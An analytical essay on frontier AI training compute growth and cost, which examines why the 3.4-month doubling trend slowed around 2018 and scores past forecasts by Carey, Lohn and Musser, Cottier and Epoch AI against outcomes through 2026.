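People often say that training compute used to double every 3.4 months and now doubles every six. The second figure comes from the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues, which found that training compute for notable models grew 4.4x a year from 2010 to 2022, doubling every 5.6 months. Epoch AI later rounded the growth rate to 4x a year, which gives a doubling time of exactly six months.

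Comparing the two figures is misleading because they describe different models over overlapping periods. OpenAI's 3.4-month figure covers 15 mostly very large systems from 2012 to 2017. The 2022 figure covers about a hundred notable models of all sizes over twelve years that include the whole period OpenAI studied, so it can't show that growth slowed.

A six-month doubling time turned out to be about right for frontier models. On Epoch AI's preferred fit, the training compute of the ten largest models has doubled every 5.8 months since 2018, almost the same as the 5.9 months for all notable models since 2010.

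Within the top ten, the slowdown appears milder, with the doubling time rising from about four months to just under six, rather than from 3.4 months to six. Epoch AI puts growth for this group at 6.9x a year from 2010 to June 2020. That period includes more than two years after the probable break, so growth before 2018 must have been somewhat faster. A rough calculation gives 8x a year, or one doubling every four months.

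### Growth since 2020

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% range is 4x to 6x a year, or one doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. The trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives a figure of about 5x a year, but it charts Epoch AI's data, so it is not an independent estimate.

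One way to check the rate is to start from GPT-3 and extrapolate. Epoch AI did this in 2024 for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The last two rows extend the exercise to later record models, in FLOP:

| Model | Predicted at 4x a year | Predicted at 5x a year | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
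| Grok 4, July 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra, by October 2026 | 2 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^26 |

Through July 2025, the training compute record stayed between the two trend lines. If compute had kept growing at 6.9x a year, the top-ten rate from before GPT-3, Grok 4 would have used about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, twelve times what it did use.

Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has probably passed it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a *New York Times* count of "nearly an octillion" calculations for Astra, about fifty million times as many as for GPT-1. That works out to about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.8 times Grok 4. The *Times* and Epoch AI give the same figure for GPT-1, so the two series are probably comparable. But Parekh doesn't explain how the newspaper arrived at the Astra figure, and if it is too high by a factor of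 two, Grok 4 is still the largest known run.

The average doubling time depends heavily on the starting point. The following are new calculations, in months, using only the first and last model in each case:

| Starting from | To Grok 4 (July 2025) | To GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Google's translation system, September 2016 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 (OpenAI's count) | 8.0 | 8.7 |
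| GPT-3, May 2020 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

(The second column runs to mid-October, when the *Times* published its count. If Astra came out earlier in the year, the true figures are slightly lower.)

The AlexNet row averages the fast years before the break with the slower ones since. The AlphaGo Zero row gives the slowest growth because it starts from an extreme outlier. GPT-3 is a better starting point for measuring recent growth, though it also used much more compute than most models of its time. This is probably why the record grew only 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, while Epoch AI finds 5x a year for the five largest language models.

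### How much developers still disclose

These estimates are getting harder to make. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. It rated nine of its estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. For eight of the speculative ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no number. Only one listed model, Inflection-2, has a note saying that its developer reported the total directly.

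When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI can estimate it from the model's test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's scores. To test the method, it hid the true figures for several models and estimated them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, equal to about six months of growth at the current rate. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

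Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which since late 2024 have improved their answers by first working through a problem at length. This extra computation raises their scores, so the old relationship between scores and training compute may no longer hold.

Even when a model has a compute estimate, that estimate can change a lot. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, while its current table gives 2.1 × 10^26, more than three times as much.

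The current table runs to September 2025 and leaves out models without a compute estimate, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. It has only three models above 10^26 FLOP, whereas Epoch AI had projected about 30 by the start of 2027. Two of the three are xAI's, so the recent part of the trend depends heavily on one company whose training compute has been relatively easy to estimate. It is unclear from the public data whether including the missing models would raise or lower the trend.

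### Whether 2025 and 2026 kept pace

The largest training runs kept pace until July 2025, but most of the best models did not. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5x a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over those two and a half years. GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's explanation is that developers had found a way to improve their models with less compute. Language models are first pre-trained on a huge amount of text. Post-training then teaches them to answer questions and solve problems, and until 2024 it usually took about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. New methods for training reasoning models made post-training far more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, developers using these methods could match a model's performance with a tenth of the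 pre-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and chose to apply these methods to a smaller model instead of waiting to apply them to a larger one.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would reach the same level in about eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. If the *Times* count is right, GPT-6 Astra used about four times as much.

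Even so, Astra's increase over the previous record is small by past standards. If training compute had grown 5x a year from Grok 4's level, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026, more than four times the estimate for Astra. Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, but Astra used only about 43 times as much as GPT-4, two generations earlier.

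A pause of this length isn't unusual. After GPT-3, the compute record rose by only about a fifth in 15 months, and Lyzhov wrote about the end of OpenAI's trend during that pause. One month after the pause ended, Google's FLAN used more than six times as much compute as GPT-3. No model set a record between Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 and Grok 3 in February 2025, which used seven times as much compute as Gemini. The present pause could also end with a large jump, and telling it apart from a lasting slowdown will take about another year of releases.

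Size has also become a weaker guide to quality. Grok 4's pre-training used more data than any earlier model's, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Amodei and Hernandez followed the largest training runs because they expected these to correspond to the most powerful models.

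The next record could come from xAI's Grok 5. In November 2025, Elon Musk said it would have six trillion parameters, twice as many as the models underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4, and xAI planned to release it in early 2026. In April 2026, Musk said xAI was training one model of that size and another with ten trillion parameters. As of early December, xAI had released neither as Grok 5, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. To match growth of 5x a year since Grok 4, a model released that month would have needed about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times what Grok 4 used.

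## Whether cost caused the slowdown

Carey, Lohn and Musser predicted that rising cost would end the 3.4-month trend, and the trend did end. But the claim that cost ended it could mean either that developers reached the most they could spend, or that they could have spent far more but did not think the next doubling was worth its price.

Carey's formula covers only the possibility that developers run out of money. It gives the date after which nobody can afford a training run large enough to stay on the trend, but it doesn't account for how much a larger model is worth to whoever pays for it.

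### How close developers came to a ceiling

The largest run was probably not getting more expensive when growth slowed. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million or more. Most estimates for GPT-3, the 2020 record model by OpenAI's count, are lower. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was about right, and Lyzhov gave a range of $5 million to $12 million. Lohn later calculated about $3 million from Amazon's full rental price and Nvidia's estimate that the run would occupy 1,024 A100 chips for a month. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development, including experiments, at $4 million.

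The comparison is rough because Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero also includes experiments. Epoch AI's standard method gives only $1.5 million, which would mean that the record run became about three times as expensive in 31 months. Either way, the sums were far below Carey's ceilings, the lowest of which was $20 billion, more than 4,000 times the cost of GPT-3.

Staying on the trend would also have been affordable. At $4.6 million, GPT-3 cost about $1,260 per petaflop/s-day. The table applies that price to the four versions of the 3.4-month trend line compared earlier:

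| Line | Compute in May 2020 (petaflop/s-days) | Cost of a run | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser | 20,000 | $25 million | 0.1% |
| Lyzhov | about 45,000 | $57 million | 0.3% |
| Fitted to 12 of OpenAI's 15 systems | about 115,000 | $145 million | 0.7% |
| Starting from AlphaGo Zero | about 1,030,000 | $1.3 billion | 6.5% |

Using deliberately low prices, Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of a training run on their own trend line at only $9.4 million, about what Carey thought DeepMind had spent in 2017. Even on the trend line from AlphaGo Zero, a run would not have cost $20 billion until mid-2021, about three years after growth slowed.

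Individual developers had lower limits than this. Sevilla and colleagues note that Microsoft gave OpenAI $500 million in cloud computing credits. If that was OpenAI's entire computing budget, it could have paid for about a hundred runs like GPT-3. The run that Lyzhov thought would return to the trend in April 2021 would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, or 40% to 300% of that budget. So OpenAI may have been near its own spending limit by then. That limit doesn't explain a slowdown in 2018, or why Google, which had far more money, didn't train such a model either.

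### Why slower spending is not yet an explanation

Hernandez told Clearer Thinking in 2023 that spending was "the main thing that slowed." He thought annual growth in spending on the largest models had fallen from about 8x to between 2x and 4x, but warned that much of the information was private.

He is very likely right, but mostly because of arithmetic. Price-performance changes slowly, so a sharp fall in compute growth almost has to bring a fall in spending growth, whatever the reason. For example, a developer who can't get chips, or can't make them work together, doesn't pay for them.

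Spending on large runs in general kept rising. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of training a top-ten model grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% range of 2.0x to 2.9x. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* gives a slower rate of about 1.6x a year for the largest models, but its data end in June 2022, before GPT-4. Each study fits a single growth rate to its whole period, so neither can show whether spending growth changed around 2018. If the cost of top-ten models rose while the cost of the record run did not, other developers were probably catching up with what DeepMind had paid in 2017.

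### Whether larger runs were worth the money

In 2020 Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that developers had been willing to scale up their systems as long as the returns exceeded the costs. If so, growth slows when developers no longer expect further scaling to return more than it costs, and they may reach that point while spending far less than they can afford.

In 2018 and 2019 the benefit of a $20 million model was unclear. AlphaGo Zero had brought DeepMind publicity, but a second Go program would presumably have brought much less, and no large language model had a product that could repay a run of that size. A commenter on Lyzhov's post argued that research money is finite and that a huge model must either bring in revenue or serve an experiment in which size matters. *On AI and Compute* suggested in 2019 that companies might also be unwilling to cut other research to pay for AI.

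Sevilla and colleagues also list budget caps as a possible cause. They cite an estimate that Google's T5 language model project, which was far from the largest of its time, might have cost $10 million in cloud computing. A research team may find it hard to get ten times that much, even at a company that could easily afford it. OpenAI's behavior after GPT-3 fits this explanation. Lohn and Musser suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products it could sell, such as the programming tool Codex.

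Lohn made the most confident statement, writing in 2023 that expense had "likely already changed the trajectory of the trend." His main evidence was diminishing returns. Using OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems, he calculated that a program written by a $10 million model would work about 64% of the time, compared with 74% for a $100 million model and 91% for a trillion-dollar model.

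I don't think this tells us much about 2018. The results come from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published five years later, so no developer could have based a decision on them at the time. A success rate also has to level off as it approaches 100%, even if the model keeps becoming more useful. Lohn acknowledges that small improvements may be especially valuable. He also found that people downloaded the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA model 25 times as often as the largest. But they had to run the models on their own or rented hardware, which favors small models regardless of how much the large ones are worth to their developers.

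Records from inside the laboratories could confirm that weak returns were the cause. The best evidence would be a 2018 or 2019 proposal for a larger training run that managers rejected because the likely results didn't justify the price, even though the chips and software were available. It would also help to know whether teams got larger budgets after finding a paying use for their models, while similar teams without one did not. None of the published explanations discussed here uses such records.

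### Idle computers

Epoch AI suggests that AI experiments before 2018 were small compared with existing computing capacity. When developers realized that larger networks gave better results, they could scale up quickly on small but fast-growing GPU clusters. Runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain, so growth slowed.

The existing capacity would have included the cloud and gaming chips that Hernandez mentioned to Koehler and colleagues. Drawing on existing capacity can support very fast growth only once.

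The size of the largest training runs fits the cost explanation well. In Epoch AI's current table, the record for training compute stayed just below the suggested threshold from September 2016 to September 2019. But Epoch AI presumably chose the threshold after looking at much the same data, so this is not an independent test.

GPT-3 provides some further support. According to Lohn and Musser, the system that trained it was effectively one of the five largest supercomputers in the world. Probably nobody had a machine that large sitting idle.

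But a training run of 10^22 FLOP became much easier to carry out during this period. At 30% utilization, it would take a month on about 1,500 of the K80 GPUs that Google used for its translation system in 2016. On V100s, which Nvidia released in 2017, it would take a month on about 100 GPUs if the software used the chip's faster, less precise arithmetic. At the $2.48 an hour that Google later charged for a V100, the run would cost about $180,000. A shortage of idle machines could therefore explain why growth slowed in 2016 or 2017 better than it explains why the record barely rose until late 2019.

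AlphaGo Zero is also an exception. OpenAI estimated that it used sixteen times the threshold amount of compute in 2017, on Google's own TPUs, so at least one company already had the dedicated hardware.

Epoch AI calls this explanation "one plausible story," but says it isn't confident in it and lacks the information to tell what caused the slowdown.

Running out of idle chips would also have made larger runs more expensive. A company with spare chips pays little beyond electricity to use them for a training run. Once they run out, the next doubling requires new chips, so the company's costs jump even if chip prices stay the same. A developer might well stop there because of cost, at a level thousands of times below any ceiling Carey considered.

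### Getting the chips to work together

OpenAI's history of the trend suggests that some of the early growth could not be repeated. The number of chips used grew 400-fold in less than five years, from AlexNet's two GPUs to the 800 in Google's architecture search. Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, announced in October 2021, used 4,480, less than six times as many as Google's search. Amodei and Hernandez, however, had expected the gains to continue.

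The methods behind the early gains worked best on problems that divide easily, such as architecture search or AlphaGo Zero's practice games, where chips seldom had to exchange results. A large language model is a single network whose parts constantly depend on each other, so developers lost the easiest way of using more chips when the largest runs moved from games to language, around 2018 and 2019.

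Developers also ran into a memory limit. According to Lohn, models with many more than a billion parameters often don't fit on one GPU. A billion-parameter model trained on as much text as GPT-3, 300 billion tokens, needs only about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Developers could have used more compute by training on far more text, but they usually built a larger model and split it across chips.

Sevilla and colleagues say this is extremely hard and often requires a dedicated engineering team. They add that mistakes are difficult to correct after training. A bug in GPT-3's preparation left some test questions in its training data, and OpenAI decided retraining the model would cost too much.

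The end of the flat period fits this explanation well. The first model to pass 10^22 FLOP by a clear margin was Nvidia's Megatron-BERT in September 2019, and it came from a project on splitting language models across GPUs. The beginning of the period fits less well, because most of the leading models of 2016 and 2017 were small enough to train without splitting. Sevilla and colleagues say only that they "suspect" these difficulties played a part, while Lohn and Musser thought coordinating the chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

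Engineering difficulty is also partly a matter of cost, because developers pay the engineers. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research and development staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost of four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Estimates that count only chips therefore understate the cost of a larger run, but not by enough to bring any developer's spending near $20 billion.

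### Shortages, secrecy and AlphaGo Zero

The global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 began too late to explain the slowdown, since Epoch AI's range for the date of the break ends in August 2019. But Sevilla and colleagues suggested the shortage as one reason for the slow growth of large-scale models over the whole period from 2016 to 2022. They report that GPUs sold for up to three times their list price in Germany and Austria in 2021 and that Nvidia struggled to supply enough A100s.

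The chip shortage may have helped cause the pause after GPT-3, but Google's FLAN ended that pause in 2021, when chips were still scarce. Sevilla and colleagues quote an analyst who said that cloud customers used to find idle GPUs and now had to wait in a queue. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that some capacity remained idle until the shortage, whereas Epoch AI thinks developers had outgrown the idle capacity before then.

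Sevilla and colleagues also list unreported training runs as a possible explanation. This is plausible for 2019. Lohn and Musser's trend line reaches GPT-3's compute in September of that year, so a single unreported run costing about $5 million would have kept up with the trend. By April 2021, the line had reached more than 40 times GPT-3's compute, or nearly $200 million at GPT-3's price. A company would have had to hide a project of that size and then release nothing that revealed it. Epoch AI's current table still contains no such run.

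AlphaGo Zero accounts for some of the apparent slowdown, and DeepMind's unusual willingness to pay for that one project is enough to explain that part. The other explanations have to account only for the milder slowdown that Epoch AI still found after excluding the AlphaGo systems.

### What restarted growth

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular way as training compute grows. In its simplest form the relationship is a power law,

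loss = k × (compute)^(−b),

where k and b are constants measured from experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by the same percentage.

Lohn explains that a developer can train a series of small models, fit the curve and predict some of a much larger model's abilities before deciding whether to build it, which makes an expensive run less risky. The curve also shows that each further improvement costs ten times as much as the last, so it can be an argument for stopping. In 2020 it was probably more useful as an argument for spending, because it gave developers a reason to expect that larger models would keep getting better.

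OpenAI released GPT-3 four months after its scaling laws paper. But Megatron-BERT had already ended the flat period before that paper appeared, so the published scaling laws can't have started the recovery. They also weren't enough to sustain it, because the recovery paused for 15 months after GPT-3, when every developer could read them.

Commercial demand did not become a strong reason to spend until later. Hernandez told Clearer Thinking in August 2023 that the latest models were economically useful enough for people to build companies on them. He expected the excitement to drive spending up for at least a few years. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

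But this demand can't explain the first large runs after GPT-3. Google released PaLM in April 2022, and GPT-4 finished training that August, according to Cottier and colleagues. ChatGPT, the first language model product with a mass audience, didn't come out until November. Google and OpenAI must have paid for those runs in the hope of future revenue, or for research and prestige.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) attributes the growth in compute mainly to companies' increasing willingness to devote data centers and engineers to large training runs. Greater willingness to spend after 2020 makes it more plausible that developers held back around 2018 because they expected too little in return. But the software for splitting models and the first very large clusters arrived at about the same time as the scaling laws. Any of these could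 have made larger runs more attractive, and we can't date the recovery precisely enough to tell their effects apart.

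## How the predictions came out

Most forecasts about the 3.4-month doubling trend can now be checked. Those who argued that it had to end were right, but most of them expected growth afterward to be much slower than the actual 4x to 5x a year.

Researchers at Epoch AI later made two forecasts using Carey's formula. In 2022, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla reran his calculation with a six-month doubling time. In January 2023, Ben Cottier forecast the cost of the most expensive training run in later years. The table shows how accurate both were, along with the earlier forecasts and a few later ones.

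| Forecast | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2018: the trend could last "several more years" | about 2021 | Growth slowed, most likely around 2018 | Wrong |
| Brockman, June 2018, speaking to Congress: the same rate for five years | June 2023 | The record was about 1/800 of what that rate implies | Wrong |
| Brockman, in writing: technology allows "substantial increases" every year for five years | June 2023 | The record rose about 130-fold | Right |
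| Carey, July 2018: the trend becomes unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years | 2022 to 2028 | It ended around 2018 | Right |
| Carey: growth might then fall back to Moore's law | after the break | Growth of 4x to 5x a year | Wrong so far |
| Garfinkel, December 2018: AI progress should slow fairly soon | no date | No lasting slowdown | Wrong |
| The 2019 reply to Garfinkel: a run of 10^25 FLOP within five years | March 2024 | GPT-4 used twice that in March 2023 | Right |
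| Lohn and Musser, January 2022: the trend breaks within two to three years at the latest | January 2025 | It had probably broken already | Right |
| Lohn and Musser: GPT-4 takes at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and about $200 million | no date | About 240,000, and $40 million to $100 million | Close |
| Lohn and Musser: progress will depend less on adding compute | no date | Compute kept growing about 5x a year | Mostly wrong |
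| Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla, 2022: six-month doubling can last 8 to 18 more years | 2030 to 2040 | Growth is still fast | Open |
| Cottier, January 2023: the top run costs $380 million in 2025, then 1.6x more each year | 2025 to 2040 | About $490 million in July 2025 | Open |
| Hernandez, August 2023: spending rises for at least a few years | about 2026 | It did | Right |
| Lohn, December 2023: companies seem more reluctant to spend more | 2024 onward | Spending rose severalfold | Wrong |
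| Cottier and colleagues, 2024: a $1 billion run | start of 2027 | Perhaps $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion by October 2026 | Close |

### OpenAI and Brockman

OpenAI had made its forecast conditional on a strong enough economic incentive, and perhaps there wasn't one. But Epoch AI's range for when the trend broke ends in August 2019, so the trend lasted at most about 15 months after OpenAI published it. Growth had probably already slowed when OpenAI wrote in its 2019 addendum that it was difficult to be confident the rapid growth would stop.

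Brockman's spoken forecast is easier to check because he gave a number of years and an illustration. His phone battery comparison implied a training run of about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2023. GPT-4, the largest known model at the time, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Brockman's written claim that technology allowed substantial yearly increases held. By OpenAI's count, nobody beat AlphaGo Zero's compute record until May 2020, but that doesn't contradict his claim, which was only about what the technology allowed. Over the full five years, the record doubled about once every eight and a half months.

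### What Carey and Garfinkel expected next

Carey's upper bound held by a wide margin. When the trend broke, the largest training run cost roughly $10 million, about one two-thousandth of the $20 billion he thought a company could spend. He was also right to doubt Brockman's five-year forecast, although the trend ended long before the money could have run out.

Carey's remarks about what would come next were less accurate. He wrote that once the trend halted, Moore's law could "come back to the fore" and training runs would keep growing slowly. If compute had doubled every two years from AlphaGo Zero onward, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Grok 4 used about 200 times as much.

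Carey pictured the trend stopping at a spending ceiling. Once developers are spending all they can, their training runs can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper or the economy grows. But in 2018 they could still raise spending 2,000-fold before reaching his ceiling for a company, which takes six to nine years if spending grows 2.4x to 3.5x a year. Nobody has reached that ceiling, so his reasoning about growth there remains untested.

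The slower growth did delay the milestones in the second half of his post. The first was 7 million petaflop/s-days, the post's figure for simulating a brain through childhood. On the 3.5-month trend, training runs would have reached it by about the end of 2021. GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 10 million petaflop/s-days, seems to have been the first to pass it, in 2026.

The 2019 reply to Garfinkel predicted a run of 10^25 FLOP within five years, and GPT-4 passed that mark in four. GPT-4 also cost far less than the $700 million the reply had estimated for such a run in late 2019.

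Garfinkel had expected AI progress to slow along with the growth in compute. Compute growth slowed but remained very fast, so this wasn't really a test of his inference. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

### Lohn and Musser's deadline and their GPT-4

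Lohn and Musser set a safe deadline for the compute trend to break. They allowed that it might already have broken, and by January 2025 their trend line was at more than 2,500 times the compute of the largest known training run. As they expected, no known run has cost nearly as much as the search for the Higgs boson.

Their estimate for GPT-4 looks more impressive. They defined GPT-4 as a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters, or 17.5 trillion, and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days (3.9 × 10^25 FLOP). That is about twice Epoch AI's later estimate for the real GPT-4, and within the range of 1.4 × 10^25 to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Lohn calculated in 2023 from OpenAI's statement that it had spent $100 million.

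The 2022 sketch was about right on compute but badly wrong on model size. Lohn's 2023 estimate for GPT-4 was only 369 billion to 520 billion parameters, and he thought it probably combined several smaller models. The sketch relied on OpenAI's 2020 scaling equations, which favored huge models trained on relatively little text. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its numbers imply about 370 billion training tokens, not much more than GPT-3's 300 billion.

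Google's Chinchilla model then showed that smaller models trained on more data gave better results. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. A 17.5-trillion-parameter model would therefore need about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times what Lohn and Musser calculated. They assumed far too many parameters and far too little compute for a model of that size, and the two errors nearly canceled.

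### Would developers stop relying on scale?

Lohn and Musser thought future progress would probably come "far more" from efficiency than from massive increases in compute. But PaLM came out three months after their brief, and by July 2025 the record for training compute had risen another 200-fold, doubling about every five months.

Lohn and Musser predicted a continuing shift from training giant general models to fine-tuning them for particular uses. They deserve some credit for expecting developers to spend more effort adapting models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but developers also kept training giant general models.

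In August 2023, Hernandez expected spending to rise for at least a few years, pointing to the companies that people were building on the new models. Four months later, Lohn wrote that companies "appear to be more reluctant to increase their spending." Hernandez made the better forecast.

Lohn was more accurate about single training runs than about companies' overall budgets. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. But their developers were spending far more on everything else, including experiments and running models for users.

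### What the largest runs have cost

The main published estimates for the years since 2020 come from Epoch AI and its collaborators. For models up to the end of 2023, Cottier and colleagues calculate an amortized cost, which is the value the chips lose during a training run plus the cost of networking and electricity. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear.

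| Model | Released | Estimated cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | roughly $3 million to $12 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | $30 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | roughly $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion |

Gemini used more compute than GPT-4 but may have cost less. Its cost is less certain because Google makes its own chips, and Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what those chips cost to produce. Costs calculated from rental prices are generally about twice the amortized costs. That may partly explain why OpenAI's figure for GPT-4, $100 million, is higher than Cottier and colleagues' $40 million, though OpenAI may also have counted other expenses.

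Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to running 100,000 chips for about three and a half months. At $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, the cost comes to about $490 million. A second calculation, based on depreciation and electricity, gives the same result.

Both calculations depend on the same estimate of chip-hours, which comes largely from vague public statements by xAI. The chips would have had to run at about 57% of their usual peak speed to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that many chip-hours. That is somewhat above the typical 30 to 50%, though lower-precision arithmetic could explain the difference. If the chips ran at the typical rate, the same compute would have cost about $560 million to $940 million.

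The figure for Astra is a new calculation. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, 9 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $880 million. Epoch AI reports that chip performance per dollar has been growing 1.49x a year, and 15 months of growth at that rate would lower the cost to about $540 million. The compute estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

The cost of the most expensive training run rose about twelvefold, or 2.9x a year, in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to chart the record cost through July 2026 and finds it roughly ten times GPT-4's.

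Cottier and colleagues extended their trend of 2.4x a year from GPT-4 and expected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. If the estimates for Astra are about right, their forecast will be off by a factor of two at most. They also quoted Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024. That now looks too early, at least for OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates spent about $500 million that year on the final runs of all the models it released.

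These figures are the cost of using the hardware. Buying it cost about $800 million for GPT-4, twenty times the amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues found that purchase costs for frontier models grew 2.5x a year. If they kept growing at that rate after GPT-4, the hardware for the largest run of October 2026 would cost a little over $20 billion, about the same as Carey's company ceiling. But his ceiling is for the cost of a single experiment, and companies use the same chips for many experiments.

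### Cottier's slower growth

In January 2023 Cottier chose a growth rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5x, for the cost of the most expensive training run. He combined the historical rates for notable models (0.49) and for the largest models (0.2).

Cottier then calculated that this rate would lead to a $200 billion training run, about 1% of US GDP, in 2035. He thought the chance of this happening by then was above 10% but not above 50%, so he looked for a lower rate. He also went lower because he agreed with Lohn and Musser that nobody would spend a sum comparable to US GDP on one model.

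Ajeya Cotra, who had published a forecast of transformative AI in 2020, expected spending on the largest training run to double only every two years after 2025. Cottier's own impression was that spending would grow by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, but he gave more weight to Cotra's view and settled on 0.2, with a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.3.

Epoch AI now reports that training costs are growing 3.5x a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. This is far above Cottier's range and higher than either of the historical rates he started with. His figure of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year was much too low for the early 2020s.

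But Cottier applied that rate only from 2025 onward, starting at $380 million. On his forecast, the most expensive training run would have cost about $485 million in July 2025, almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4, and about $870 million in October 2026, near the top of the range for Astra. If costs had grown 3.5x a year from the same starting point, the October 2026 figure would have been about $3.6 billion.

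So far, growth in the record run has therefore been closer to Cottier's forecast than to Epoch AI's current growth rate. Two models are too few to be sure, and one much larger run could reverse the comparison. Cottier's 0.2 was an average for the whole period until transformative AI arrived. He expected faster growth over some periods of two to five years, because he thought investment would jump once AI clearly affected the economy.

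Cottier's starting point was much better than a simple extrapolation would have been. Extending the historical trend from Minerva, a 2022 Google model, gave only $60 million for the start of 2025. He raised the figure because he thought his method underestimated costs and because other estimates were higher. Cotra's guess for 2025 was $1 billion, which Cottier had considered about ten times too high. Grok 4's estimated cost was about half of Cotra's guess.

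### When fast growth might end

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla asked how long training compute could keep doubling every six months. They considered three scenarios:

| Scenario | Years for computation to get ten times cheaper | Extra years from specialized chips | How long fast growth lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bearish" | 12 | almost none | 8 years, to 2030 | 75% |
| "Middle of the road" | about 7 | about 3 | 12 years, to 2034 | 20% |
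| "Bullish" | 4 | about 6 | 18 years, to 2040 | 5% |

None of these dates has arrived. If price-performance grows 1.49x a year, computation becomes ten times cheaper in 5.8 years, which is between the second and third scenarios. That is faster than the first scenario, which they considered by far the most likely.

Carey had used his formula to set an upper bound, but they centered their probabilities for when growth would actually slow on such upper-bound dates. This makes sense only if developers keep raising spending until they near the ceiling. They did call their results "projections, not predictions," and warned that they did not expect them to be especially accurate.

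In their simulations, growth shifts gradually from the fast rate toward the Moore's law rate. They wrote that the two rates have equal weight on the chosen end date, but their formula gives the fast rate a weight of e^(−1/2), or about 61%. The simulated fast growth therefore lasts slightly longer than they described.

For 2025 they projected a largest run of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. On January 1, the largest known model was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which was inside the range. Grok 3 came out in February with seven times as much compute as Gemini, and Grok 4 in July with ten times as much. The projection was therefore good for the start of 2025 but several times too low from February on.

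The projection for 2030 is about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The record would have to grow about 3.4x a year from Astra to reach that by the start of 2030.

### Company budgets and Carey's ceilings

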